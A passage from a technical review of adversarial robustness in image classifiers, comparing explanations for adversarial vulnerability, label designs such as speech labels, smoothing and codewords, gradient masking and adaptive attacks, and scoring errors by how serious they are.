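The high correlation at the top is partly a result of using only two dimensions. All ten logits then depend on the same two numbers, so an attack can't change one logit without predictably changing most of the others.

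The third column is a problem for the account, because reducing the overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 barely changed the accuracy under attack. Of the images each network classified correctly, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a lack of capacity isn't what makes the networks vulnerable, since capacity affected accuracy on ordinary and blurred or noisy images much more. But the figures also show that removing most of the overlap between classes doesn't make a real network robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

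Their networks learned which classes are alike. They placed cat closer to dog than to unlike classes, and networks trained from different random starts arrived at similar arrangements. In this account, the similarities a network has learned help shape an attack, which is nearly the opposite of the missing-similarity explanation.

### Replies from late 2025 and 2026

Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* The paper proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. Elimadi used the toy model of Gorton and Lewis with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity level tested.

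However, the design makes this result likely. The strong features reach values of up to 6, and the weak ones only 0.2. At the highest sparsity tested, about three strong features are active at a time, so the input has length 10 and the attack's budget is about 1. The attack can therefore change a weak feature by five times its largest value. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that real networks work this way.

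*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against a simple link. It estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its learned directions. Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. The number tended to rise when the task was easy for the size of the network and fall when the task was hard. Because this measure and the one Gorton and Lewis used are both indirect, the disagreement may come from the measurements. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

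### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about which pairs of classes are cheap to cross and what would make attacks harder:

| Account | Cheap pairs | Attacks get harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing similarity | All pairs, about equally | Labels show which classes are alike |
| Non-robust features | Pairs that a faint, reliable pattern separates | Training images lose such patterns |
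| Class-identifying directions | Any pair whose target has a strong direction, especially if its score starts close | The network uses more complex features |
| Superposition | Pairs for which many small overlaps add up | The network has room for its features |

The missing-similarity and non-robust-features explanations both attribute these perturbations to a distinction that the training loss leaves out, either between near misses and worse mistakes or between robust and fragile features. Both predict that a small perturbation can change a classifier's label for a cat image to "truck". Only missing similarity predicts that changing the label to "dog" takes an equally large perturbation, and measurements contradict that. Superposition makes no clear prediction about which of the two labels takes a larger perturbation, because shared features can make a similar class either easier or harder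 to reach.

A decisive comparison would change one thing at a time. Ilyas and colleagues changed the images and kept the labels, and robustness rose. The reverse experiment would keep the images and the network but change the labels to reflect how similar the classes are. It would also need a control with equally soft labels but shuffled similarities, so that cat is close to truck and far from dog. If the shuffled labels helped just as much, similarity would not be the reason for the gain in robustness.

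## Whether label vectors that encode similarity make classifiers more robust

Published experiments give little evidence that adding similarity to labels makes classifiers more robust, as it should if classifiers were fragile because their labels leave it out. Several new kinds of label have made standard attacks fail more often, but labels with meaningless similarities did about as well as any others, and most of the gains disappeared against better attacks designed later.

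These experiments change labels in three ways. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, so the one-hot label for cat is (1, 0, 0). Softening this label moves part of the 1 to the wrong classes. If both get the same share, as in (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the label still doesn't encode similarity. A label that encodes similarity gives dog more than truck, as in (0.8, 0.18, 0.02), or is a longer vector that lies closer to dog's vector than to truck's. Perotti and colleagues build such labels by counting the levels of a class tree that two classes share, or by multiplying the classes' word vectors. They then mix the result with the one-hot label. Maximal spacing does the opposite of encoding similarity. It gives each class a fixed point and puts these points as far apart as possible, so dog is as far from cat as truck is.

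### The argument for equal spacing

*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) makes the case for maximal spacing with a simple model of the representation. Suppose each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. If two centres are $\Delta$ apart, the boundary runs halfway between them, and the average distance from a picture to that boundary is

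$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\left(1 - 2\Phi\left(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For well-separated clouds this is almost exactly $\Delta/2$. An attacker who wants any error will use the closest pair of classes. For centres of a fixed length, this favours equal spacing, which makes the smallest distance between them as large as possible.

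If ten class centres of length 1 are equally spaced, as in a collapsed network, every boundary is 0.745 from the centres on either side. Labels that encoded similarity by placing cat and dog 60 degrees apart would reduce the distance between their centres to 1, and the distance from each centre to their boundary to 0.5. By this measure, encoding similarity makes a classifier a third less robust for cats and dogs. But these distances are in the representation, so they don't show how large a pixel change an attack needs.

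### Spoken words as labels

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of labels. They used a text-to-speech program to pronounce the name of each class, and turned each recording into a spectrogram, a 64×64 grid that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. They then trained a VGG19, a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-110, each with a small decoder, to produce the spectrogram of a picture's class, so every picture of a bird had the same spectrogram of the word "bird" as its target. The predicted class was the one whose spectrogram was closest to the output.

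They compared speech with one-hot labels and with several controls of the same size:

- Shuffled speech, which they made by cutting a spectrogram into 64 slices along the time axis and changing their order.
- Random matrices, with every value drawn independently.
- Gaussian compositions, each a sum of ten blobs at random positions.
- Constant matrices, with a single number repeated in every cell and a different number for each class.

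On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-110 scored 93.2% with one-hot labels, 92.7% with speech labels and 92.9% with shuffled speech labels. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 70.0%, 69.5% and 69.4%, in the same order. Accuracy was lower with constant matrices as labels, especially on CIFAR-100, where it fell to 24.5%.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the networks with FGSM and a five-step iterative version of it, both untargeted and with a random target class. The largest budget was 0.3 on rescaled pixel values, or about 15/255 on the usual scale. On both datasets, all three networks resisted these attacks much better when trained with speech labels than with one-hot labels. Shuffled speech, Gaussian compositions and random matrices also did much better than one-hot labels. Constant matrices were the worst of the large labels.

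The results with shuffled labels are evidence against similarity as the cause. On CIFAR-10, shuffling raised the average distance between labels from 12.95 to 18.87. The order of the slices must therefore have differed between classes, because shuffling every spectrogram in the same way would have left the distances unchanged. The standard deviation of the distances fell from 2.70 to 1.53, so the shuffled labels were more evenly spaced. If the speech labels had worked because some were closer together than others, shuffling should have removed much of the benefit. Random matrices also worked, and they are a stricter control because any similarity between them is accidental.

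Speech labels are close when two words sound alike, as "dog" and "frog" do, which has little to do with how alike the animals are. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels can improve these scores without encoding useful similarity, but it doesn't show that similarity in meaning would add nothing. Chen and colleagues also made labels from BERT and GloVe (a set of word vectors), both of which do reflect meaning, but their discussion of the attacks concentrates on the other labels.

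They credit the robustness to high dimension and entropy, but high dimension can't be essential, because short random vectors resisted the attacks about as well as large ones. The large labels did do better when training data was scarce. The training loss could also be a cause, since the one-hot networks used cross-entropy while the others used the Huber loss, which measures the distance between the output and the target. However, Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement from label smoothing, which keeps cross-entropy.

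A comparison in text classification supports the same conclusion. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) studied language models that classify a text by filling in a word for its class. Replacing the meaningful words for four news categories with "jack", "john", "ann" and "ruby" changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point. The models had plenty of training to learn what each name stood for.

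The attacks on the speech labels were also weak. The untargeted attack pushes the output away from the spectrogram for "bird", but an output with 4,096 values can move a long way from "bird" without getting closer to any other word. The nearest word would then still be "bird", and the attack would fail even if a perturbation of the allowed size could reach another class. A much better test would target every wrong word in turn, with more steps and several starting points.

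### How a defence can hide gradients

A new label can make an attack fail without making any wrong class harder to reach. Suppose a two-class network's cat logit is 2 higher than its dog logit for a picture of a cat. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its prediction for any picture, so the smallest change to the cat picture that makes the network predict dog stays the same. But the probability of dog falls from 0.12 to about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, as in the defence that Croce and Hein studied, leaving PGD no direction to follow.

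This is an example of gradient masking. In other cases the gradient isn't zero but points in an unhelpful direction, so the attack misses a nearby error. Accuracy under attack then reflects the attack's failure and is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest wrong class.

One sign of masking is that an attack succeeds less often when it takes more steps. Another is that an attacker with full access to a network does no better than one who can only reuse pictures that fooled another network. A third is that a classifier does better than guessing when the attacker has a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, because that budget is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

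The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is tailored to a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to break thirteen defences from leading conferences, although most of the original papers had already tried some kind of adaptive attack. They emphasise that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. A defence that survives a standard set of attacks may therefore still fail against one designed for it.

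### Distillation as a defence

Defensive distillation is particularly relevant because its labels do encode class similarity. Like ordinary distillation, it trains a second network on a first network's softened probabilities, which contain dark knowledge. Both networks train at a high temperature, and the second returns to a temperature of 1 after training.

That last step masks the gradients. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits 100 times as far apart to produce the same probabilities, and these gaps remain when the temperature returns to 1. The effect is the same as multiplying the logits in the cat example. Tramèr and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a large constant is enough to break the defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses logits instead of probabilities, also defeated it. Chen and colleagues note that attacks that built their pictures on a substitute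 network defeated it too.

The original success of distillation is therefore not evidence that similarity in the labels protects a classifier. Similarity could still have a small effect that the masking concealed, but detecting it would require comparing the smallest changes that cause misclassification in classifiers trained with and without the dark knowledge.

### Softened labels

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, make the case for softer labels. They write the label as $(1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha q$, where $t$ is the one-hot label, $\alpha$ is the amount of probability to move and $q$ determines which classes receive it. Training on this label is equivalent to adding a penalty to the usual loss:

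$$L_{\text{soft}} = L + \alpha\left(z_y - \sum_j q_j z_j\right)$$

The penalty discourages large gaps between the correct logit and the logits of the classes in $q$. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that this makes a network less overconfident and so less vulnerable.

Goibert and Dohmatob tried several choices of $q$. Ordinary label smoothing divides the probability evenly. A "second-best" version gives all of it to the wrong class that the network currently ranks highest, which for a cat would usually be dog. An "adversarial" version gives it to the class the network ranks lowest, perhaps truck. They report that label smoothing generally improved robustness on three datasets, and they suggest the adversarial version as the default. If the improvement came mainly from encoding similarity, a label that favours the least similar class should be a poor choice.

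Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether the robustness from ordinary smoothing is real. Their CIFAR-10 labels were extremely soft, with 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. They compared a network trained on these labels, without attacks, with the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. All attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the figures are accuracies:

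| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| FGSM | 56.9% | 67.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 74.8% |
| Several target classes in turn | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| PGD variant from AutoAttack | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| PGD from more varied starting points | 49.1% | 0.15% |

Label smoothing looks much more robust than adversarial training against ordinary PGD, and it loses almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. But PGD succeeded less often with 20 smaller steps than with 10 larger ones, which suggests gradient masking. The last attack starts from points that already change the network's outputs in different ways, and repeats the search 20 times. It found errors within 8/255 of nearly every picture, including errors that ordinary PGD had missed.

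Fu and colleagues used PGD to make pictures that fool a standard model, then tested other models on them. A model trained with label smoothing classified 8.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 74.8% when PGD attacked it directly. An adversarially trained model classified 85.2% of such pictures correctly. They conclude that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness.

This doesn't rule out a small increase in the distance to the nearest error, since a network can become slightly harder to fool and still fail on every image at 8/255. Softening labels may also still be useful during adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites evidence that moderate smoothing helps in that setting and that too much can hurt. Its own experiment combined smoothing with training on single-step attacks, and showed that smoothing can make such models look more robust than they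 are by masking their gradients.

Unlike uniform smoothing, labels based on human disagreement encode which classes are similar. CIFAR-10H records how often people chose each class for every CIFAR-10 test picture, so a blurry cat might get 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced these labels and reported that training on them also improved resistance to attacks. That improvement could come from the labels being softer than one-hot labels, so it can be attributed to similarity only if they beat labels that give the same 0.3 to a random wrong class. The comparison would also need to include the kinds of attack that revealed label smoothing's weaknesses.

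### Classes as far apart as possible

Equal spacing has not done better against adaptive attacks. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) based a defence on the argument for equal spacing. The defence fixes the class centres in advance so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible, and trains the network to move each picture's representation towards the centre of its class. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest centre.

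Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of the defence's logits, which are negative distances from the centres, was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and cross-entropy and moved each picture's representation towards every wrong centre in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of about 8/255. Small pixel changes could still move a picture from one centre to another, even though the centres may well have been ideally spaced.

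Error-correcting codes apply the same idea to strings of zeros and ones. Each class gets a codeword, a separate network predicts each digit, and the classifier chooses the class with the closest codeword. If every two codewords differ in at least seven digits, the classifier still chooses the right class when up to three digits are wrong. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that larger distances between codewords are meant to force an attacker to make larger changes. This works only if digits are hard to flip together, so the defence is also designed to make the networks' errors independent.

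The paper that proposed this defence reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every picture the same grey. Tramèr and colleagues took the second result as a clear sign of gradient masking, and traced it to a chain of sigmoids and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed these steps from the attack and changed its loss, accuracy dropped below 20%. Trying all nine wrong classes from several starting points brought it below 5%. Researchers still work on the idea. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), for example, uses learned codes for adversarial defence.

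These failures don't show that equal spacing is harmful, or that similarity would have worked better.

### Random codewords and the training loss

New labels usually need a new loss, which can have a large effect of its own. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two. They trained one DenseNet with one-hot labels and cross-entropy, another with one-hot labels and squared error, and a third with squared error and a random codeword of 128 numbers for each class. All three scored about 93% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks:

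| Targeted attack | One-hot, cross-entropy | One-hot, squared error | Random codewords, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 100% | 44% | 47% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 86% | 36% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to codewords | 100% | not tested | 87% |

Against PGD, the whole improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy with squared error, not from the codewords. The codewords' apparent benefit against the Carlini–Wagner attack arises largely because the attack is designed for networks with one logit per class, while the codeword network has 128 outputs that don't correspond to classes. When Saito and Roy made the attack compare the outputs with the codewords themselves, its success rate rose to 87%, almost the same as for one-hot labels with squared error.

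Even the remaining difference from cross-entropy may not be real. In the untargeted PGD test, the codeword network still classified 84% of pictures correctly at a budget of 0.1, which is about 25/255, or three times the usual budget. Adversarially trained networks do far worse than these networks appear to, even at much smaller budgets. Saito and Roy did find that squared error lowered the upper bounds on how much the convolutional layers can stretch a change, by up to a factor of three. This could make a network more robust, but only if the distances between its classes don't shrink as well.

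The random codewords don't encode class similarity, so their results resemble those of Chen and colleagues' random matrices. In both cases, a new output format made standard attacks less successful. Saito and Roy's adapted attack suggests that much of the benefit of Chen and colleagues' labels could also disappear against a similar attack.

### Class vectors from text

CLIP provides a different kind of test because its class vectors come from language. To classify a picture, it encodes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose text vector has the smallest angle to the picture's vector. Similar class names tend to get similar vectors, so CLIP's class vectors contain information about similarity that one-hot labels lack.

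This has not made it robust. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* attacked CLIP with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. It also attacked a version whose image encoder had gone through adversarial training on ImageNet with a method called TeCoA. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | CLIP, unaltered | CLIP, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
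|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.1% | 1.5% | 58.7% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 10.6% | 75.9% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 4.9% | 46.3% | 34.2% |
| STL-10 | 97.2% | 38.5% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| Average of 15 datasets | 64.9% | 7.2% | 52.6% | 38.9% |

PGD already succeeded on almost every ImageNet picture, so gradient masking can't be hiding much weakness there. TeCoA leaves the text vectors unchanged, so the original and adversarially trained versions had the same similarities between classes. Training on attacked pictures still raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 41.5%.

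*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. CLIP seems to be about as fragile, but it also differs from those models in its training data and method, so we can't tell from this rough comparison whether its text vectors help slightly or not at all. The results show that a classifier can have class vectors based on meaning and still fail after a tiny change to the image.

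### An experiment that could decide

Perotti and colleagues suggest that similarity-based labels could smooth the boundaries between classes by keeping turtles away from rifles. Testing this requires a control that changes which classes are similar and nothing else:

1. Make a label vector for every class from an outside measure of similarity, such as WordNet.
2. For the control, reassign the same vectors at random, so that cat might get ship's vector and dog might get deer's. The set of distances between labels stays exactly the same, as do their dimension and entropy.
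3. Train the same network on the same pictures with the same loss, using the real labels, several random reassignments and a set of equally spaced vectors. Repeat each training run.
4. Attack every network by moving its output towards each wrong class's vector, from many starting points. Also try pictures that fooled the other networks.
5. Record the smallest successful change for each wrong class, instead of accuracy at one budget.

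The shuffled speech labels did not satisfy the second step, because shuffling also moved them further apart. Repeated runs are necessary because the effect could be small, as it was when Bai and colleagues encouraged similar outputs within each superclass.

The last step matters because similarity could make some errors harder to cause and others easier. Suppose that with shuffled labels a cat picture needs a change of 1.0 to be classified as a dog and 1.5 to be classified as a truck, and that with the real labels it needs 0.8 and 2.5. The real labels would make the worse mistake much harder to cause, but an attacker who wants any mistake at all would need a smaller change. The classifier would be more robust to untargeted attacks only if the smaller of the two numbers increased.

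## Training and scoring classifiers by how serious an error is

People could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier has improved if it becomes easier to make it label cats as dogs but harder to make it label them as trucks. The usual count of successful attacks gives both errors the same weight, but whether it should depends on what the classifier is for.

One argument for counting all errors equally is that a change too small to see shouldn't alter the answer at all. Mopuri and colleagues accept this for robustness itself, although they propose graded scores. Counting errors equally also requires no judgment about which classes are close. It is the stricter test, because a classifier that makes no serious errors within a perturbation budget may still make minor ones. It suits a survey of frog species, where mistaking one species for another spoils the data.

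Grading errors by seriousness makes more sense for a household robot. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* gives the example of a robot loading a dishwasher, whose owner will forgive it for putting in a place mat but not a phone. Grading also makes sense for security because, as Zhang and Evans (2018) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, attackers benefit from only some errors. An attacker gains a lot by passing off a malicious program as harmless, but usually gains little from the reverse. Training a network to resist every possible error therefore uses much of its capacity on errors that hardly matter.

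### Three ways to measure severity

Superclass accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier puts in the right superclass, whether or not it gets the exact class.

A second measure uses a tree of classes, such as one taken from WordNet. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, define the severity $d(y, \hat y)$ of mistaking class $y$ for class $\hat y$ as the height of their lowest common ancestor in the tree. One can average this over the mistakes alone or over all pictures, with correct answers counting as zero. The two averages are related by

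$$\text{severity per picture} = \text{error rate} \times \text{severity per mistake}$$

The third measure is a fooling rate with a threshold. Mopuri and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the new class is sufficiently unlike the old one. They use the Wu–Palmer similarity,

$$\text{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{depth of the lowest common ancestor}}{\text{depth of } a + \text{depth of } b}$$

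and a threshold of 0.7, which about 95% of ImageNet class pairs fall below.

Suppose a tree has a root, a branch for animals, a branch for vehicles, and individual classes below them. Cat and dog meet at height 1, and cat and truck meet at the root, at height 2. If the root has depth 1, the Wu–Palmer similarity is 0.67 for cat and dog and 0.33 for cat and truck, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two pairs in this small tree. Two models classify ten attacked cat pictures. Model A labels seven as cats, one as a dog and two as trucks. Model B labels five as cats, four as dogs and one as a truck.

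| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 70% | 50% | A |
| Superclass accuracy | 80% | 90% | B |
| Severity per mistake | 1.67 | 1.20 | B |
| Severity per picture | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Fooling rate, similarity below 0.5 | 20% | 10% | B |

Severity per mistake is the easiest of these to misread, because it improves when a model adds mild mistakes to the serious ones it already makes. For example, Bertinetto and colleagues used unaltered pictures from 608 ImageNet classes to compare an ordinary network with one trained on label vectors that Barz and Denzler had derived from the class tree. Severity per mistake fell from 6.97 to 6.69, but the error rate rose from 31.6% to 41.5%, so severity per picture rose from 2.20 to 2.78.

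Severity per picture, by contrast, follows the plain error rate so closely that it adds little. The organisers of the ImageNet competition dropped their hierarchical score after 2011 because it ranked the entries in the same order as the plain scores.

These scores also depend on the tree's design. Adding a level for mammals between cats and animals would raise the severity of mistaking a cat for a truck from 2 to 3, even with the same classifier. *Hier-COS* (2025) warns that scores based on common ancestors are hard to interpret and to compare between trees.

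The seriousness of an error can also be built into the limit on how much an attack may change a picture, instead of into the score. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) measures a change to a picture by how far it moves the picture towards training pictures of other classes. Blur and noise can then count as small changes even when they alter the pixels a lot. The measure can also account for WordNet distances between the classes.

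### Redirected errors

A defence can improve a graded score under attack without making any serious error harder to cause. Let $S(y)$ be the superclass of the correct class. The smallest change that takes a picture out of it is

$$D_{\text{far}}(x) = \min_{t \notin S(y)} D_t(x)$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels a cat picture as a dog after a change of 5/255 and as a truck after a change of 7/255, and attacks may change the picture by up to 8/255. An untargeted attack could produce either label. If new training reduces the change needed for dog to 2/255 and leaves truck at 7/255, more attacks will probably end in dog, and every graded score will improve. But a targeted attack can still produce truck with a change of 7/255. Checking whether $D_{\text{far}}$ has risen requires attacks targeted at the distant classes.

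Ma and colleagues did this for two robust CIFAR-100 models with the same design. One had ordinary adversarial training, and the other had trained on attacks aimed at random classes outside the superclass. All attacks had 200 steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Score under attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Trained on distant targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact class, untargeted attack | 20.9% | 16.8% |
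| Superclass, untargeted attack | 37.0% | 40.8% |
| Superclass, every outside class tried in turn | 24.0% | 21.0% |

The model trained on distant targets does worse on the plain score but better on the graded one, unless the attacker looks for a distant class. Random distant targets may be so easy to resist that the model learns little from them.

In another experiment, which failed more badly, they added a second cross-entropy term to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to penalise the network for giving probability to the wrong superclass. Superclass accuracy under an untargeted attack rose from 84.1% to 87.4%, which on its own would look like an improvement. But when the attack tried every class outside the correct superclass, superclass accuracy fell from 77.4% with ordinary adversarial training to 22.3% with the extra term.

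### A coarse classifier followed by fine ones

The defence that Ma and colleagues recommend splits the task between several networks. A coarse network chooses among superclasses, and each superclass $z$ has a fine network that chooses among its members. The probability of a class is the product of the two:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

If the coarse network gives "animal" 0.9 and the animal network gives "cat" 0.6, the probability of cat is 0.54. Each network goes through adversarial training separately, so the coarse one can devote itself to the boundary between superclasses. The table compares a single network with this arrangement, using ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The last column shows how often attacks on every class outside the superclass failed:

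| Dataset | Training | Exact class, unaltered | Superclass, every outside class tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.3% → 79.8% | 72.0% → 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.7% → 77.8% | 79.8% → 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | Adversarial | 62.0% → 57.5% | 42.2% → 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes | TRADES | 59.3% → 55.4% | 48.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | Adversarial | 58.6% → 48.5% | 24.0% → 24.4% |
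| CIFAR-100, all classes | TRADES | 57.1% → 46.6% | 28.8% → 28.9% |

On the two smaller tasks, the defence seems to have made distant classes harder to reach without making the network more robust in general. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on exact classes under an untargeted attack fell from 47.7% to 43.8%, so the new design is easier to attack for someone who wants any error.

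On the full CIFAR-100, the gains are negligible. Ma and colleagues ran the targeted attacks on 1,000 pictures, so a gain of 0.4 points is four pictures, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points. Their method also uses 21 networks with about 100 million weights in total, compared with 26 million for the single network.

Multiplying two probabilities could make the defence harder to attack without making it more robust. An attacker who wants an image classified as any vehicle mainly has to fool the coarse network, while an attack on the whole system also optimises for a particular vehicle. Ma and colleagues therefore attacked the coarse network alone on CIFAR-100. This lowered superclass accuracy to zero for a version without adversarial training, compared with 3.3% under the attack on the whole system. For the adversarially trained versions, the coarse-only attack was less effective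 than the attack on the whole system, which is mildly reassuring about the results above, although it used 20 steps instead of 200.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* has since applied the idea to models that match images with text. It fine-tunes them on attacks against classes and superclasses at several levels of a tree. It represents the tree in hyperbolic space, where the possible margin between classes grows with depth.

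### Learning the tree from the top

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, kept a single network and changed the order in which it learns. Their dataset, iNaturalist-H, has 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The training is a curriculum:

1. Train the network on attacked pictures to recognise only the broadest groups.
2. Give each subgroup a copy of its parent group's last-layer weights.
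3. Train on the subgroups, and repeat until the network is classifying species.

They tested it with attacks that take the tree into account. One, the greater hierarchical attack, uses the ordinary loss but leaves out all wrong classes less than $h$ levels away from the correct one. Another, the node-based attack, takes the highest logit in each group at height $h$ and tries to change the group. So they did test against attackers who aim for distant classes, although they didn't try each distant class in turn. These are the results without and with the curriculum, for a budget of 8/255 and a height of 3:

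| Attack | Exact class correct | Severity per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% → 23.3% | 3.76 → 3.49 |
| PGD | 4.3% → 6.1% | 3.71 → 3.49 |
| Greater hierarchical | 5.4% → 7.5% | 3.79 → 3.58 |
| Node-based | 5.7% → 7.8% | 3.87 → 3.66 |

Jeanneret and colleagues report gains of 1.85 points in accuracy and 0.17 in severity, averaged over all budgets and attacks. The accuracy gains persisted when they combined the node-based attack with AutoAttack, which makes those gains more credible.

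The curriculum lowered the average severity only by making the network's ordinary mistakes milder. The averages include pictures that the network got wrong before any attack, and at 8/255 these make up more than four fifths of the mistakes. The remaining mistakes, which the node-based attack caused, have an average severity of about 4.5 both with and without the curriculum.

Some of the gain in accuracy also comes from better recognition of unaltered pictures. Jeanneret and colleagues compared training with and without the curriculum at identical settings and a budget of 4/255. With the curriculum, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 12.2% under PGD and from 29.6% to 34.1% without an attack, so the share of correctly classified pictures that were still classified correctly under attack fell slightly, from 37% to 36%. In the table above, where each model had its own best settings, that share rose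 from 29% to 34% for the node-based attack. The curriculum may therefore make distant classes somewhat harder for attacks to reach, but the evidence is weak.

### Training on attacks aimed at similar classes

*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* takes almost the opposite approach to training on distant targets. For each CIFAR-100 image, it picks one of the five classes closest to the image's own in WordNet and runs a targeted PGD attack towards it. The version that worked best used an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, large enough to make some changes visible, and labels that gave 0.5 each to the original class and the target. The network was trained this way for 200 epochs, then with standard training for another 100.

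Under untargeted attacks with budgets of 1.5 to 2, this network made the least severe mistakes of all those compared. Its mistakes were also milder than a standard network's on pictures with the highest level of damage, for 15 of 19 types of damage such as blur and noise. The standard network did better on lightly damaged pictures.

Versions without the final standard training didn't beat the standard network, and ordinary adversarial training made the network's mistakes considerably more severe. The paper suggests that non-robust features may carry information about which classes are related. Alternatively, the scores may cover different pictures, because an attack makes a standard network fail even on typical pictures, while a robust network fails mostly on hard ones.

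The experiment used no attacks aimed at distant classes, so its results are what one would expect from redirected errors. The half-and-half labels teach the network to give "dog" a high probability once a cat picture has moved towards dog, which probably makes that error easier to cause. That would be acceptable for a robot working in bad light, but the method has not been shown to help against an attacker who wants a particular serious error.

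### Grading by harm

A tree isn't necessary for grading errors. Zhang and Evans use a table of costs, in which $C_{yt}$ is the harm of mistaking class $y$ for class $t$, and add a term to the usual loss:

$$L + \alpha \log\left(1 + \sum_{t \neq y} C_{yt}\, e^{-J_t}\right)$$

Here $J_t$ is a guaranteed minimum for the gap $z_y - z_t$ under any change within the budget. If every cost is 1, the added term is an ordinary cross-entropy loss for the worst case. If $C_{yt}$ is 0, the network spends no effort on preventing that error. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, these are the shares of pictures that they could not guarantee against the listed error:

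| Error to prevent | Training against all errors | Training against this error |
|---|---|---|
| Any animal to any vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Any vehicle to any animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Cat to airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |

This result is the best evidence that training can protect the boundary between distant classes, because a guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including those aimed at a distant class. Part of the improvement may come from the new networks being easier to verify rather than more robust. The budget is also small, and the method works only for small networks.

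Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended such guarantees to larger ones. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote. If a share $p_y$ of the votes goes to the correct class and $p_t$ to class $t$, no change with an $L_2$ length below

$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_t)\right)$$

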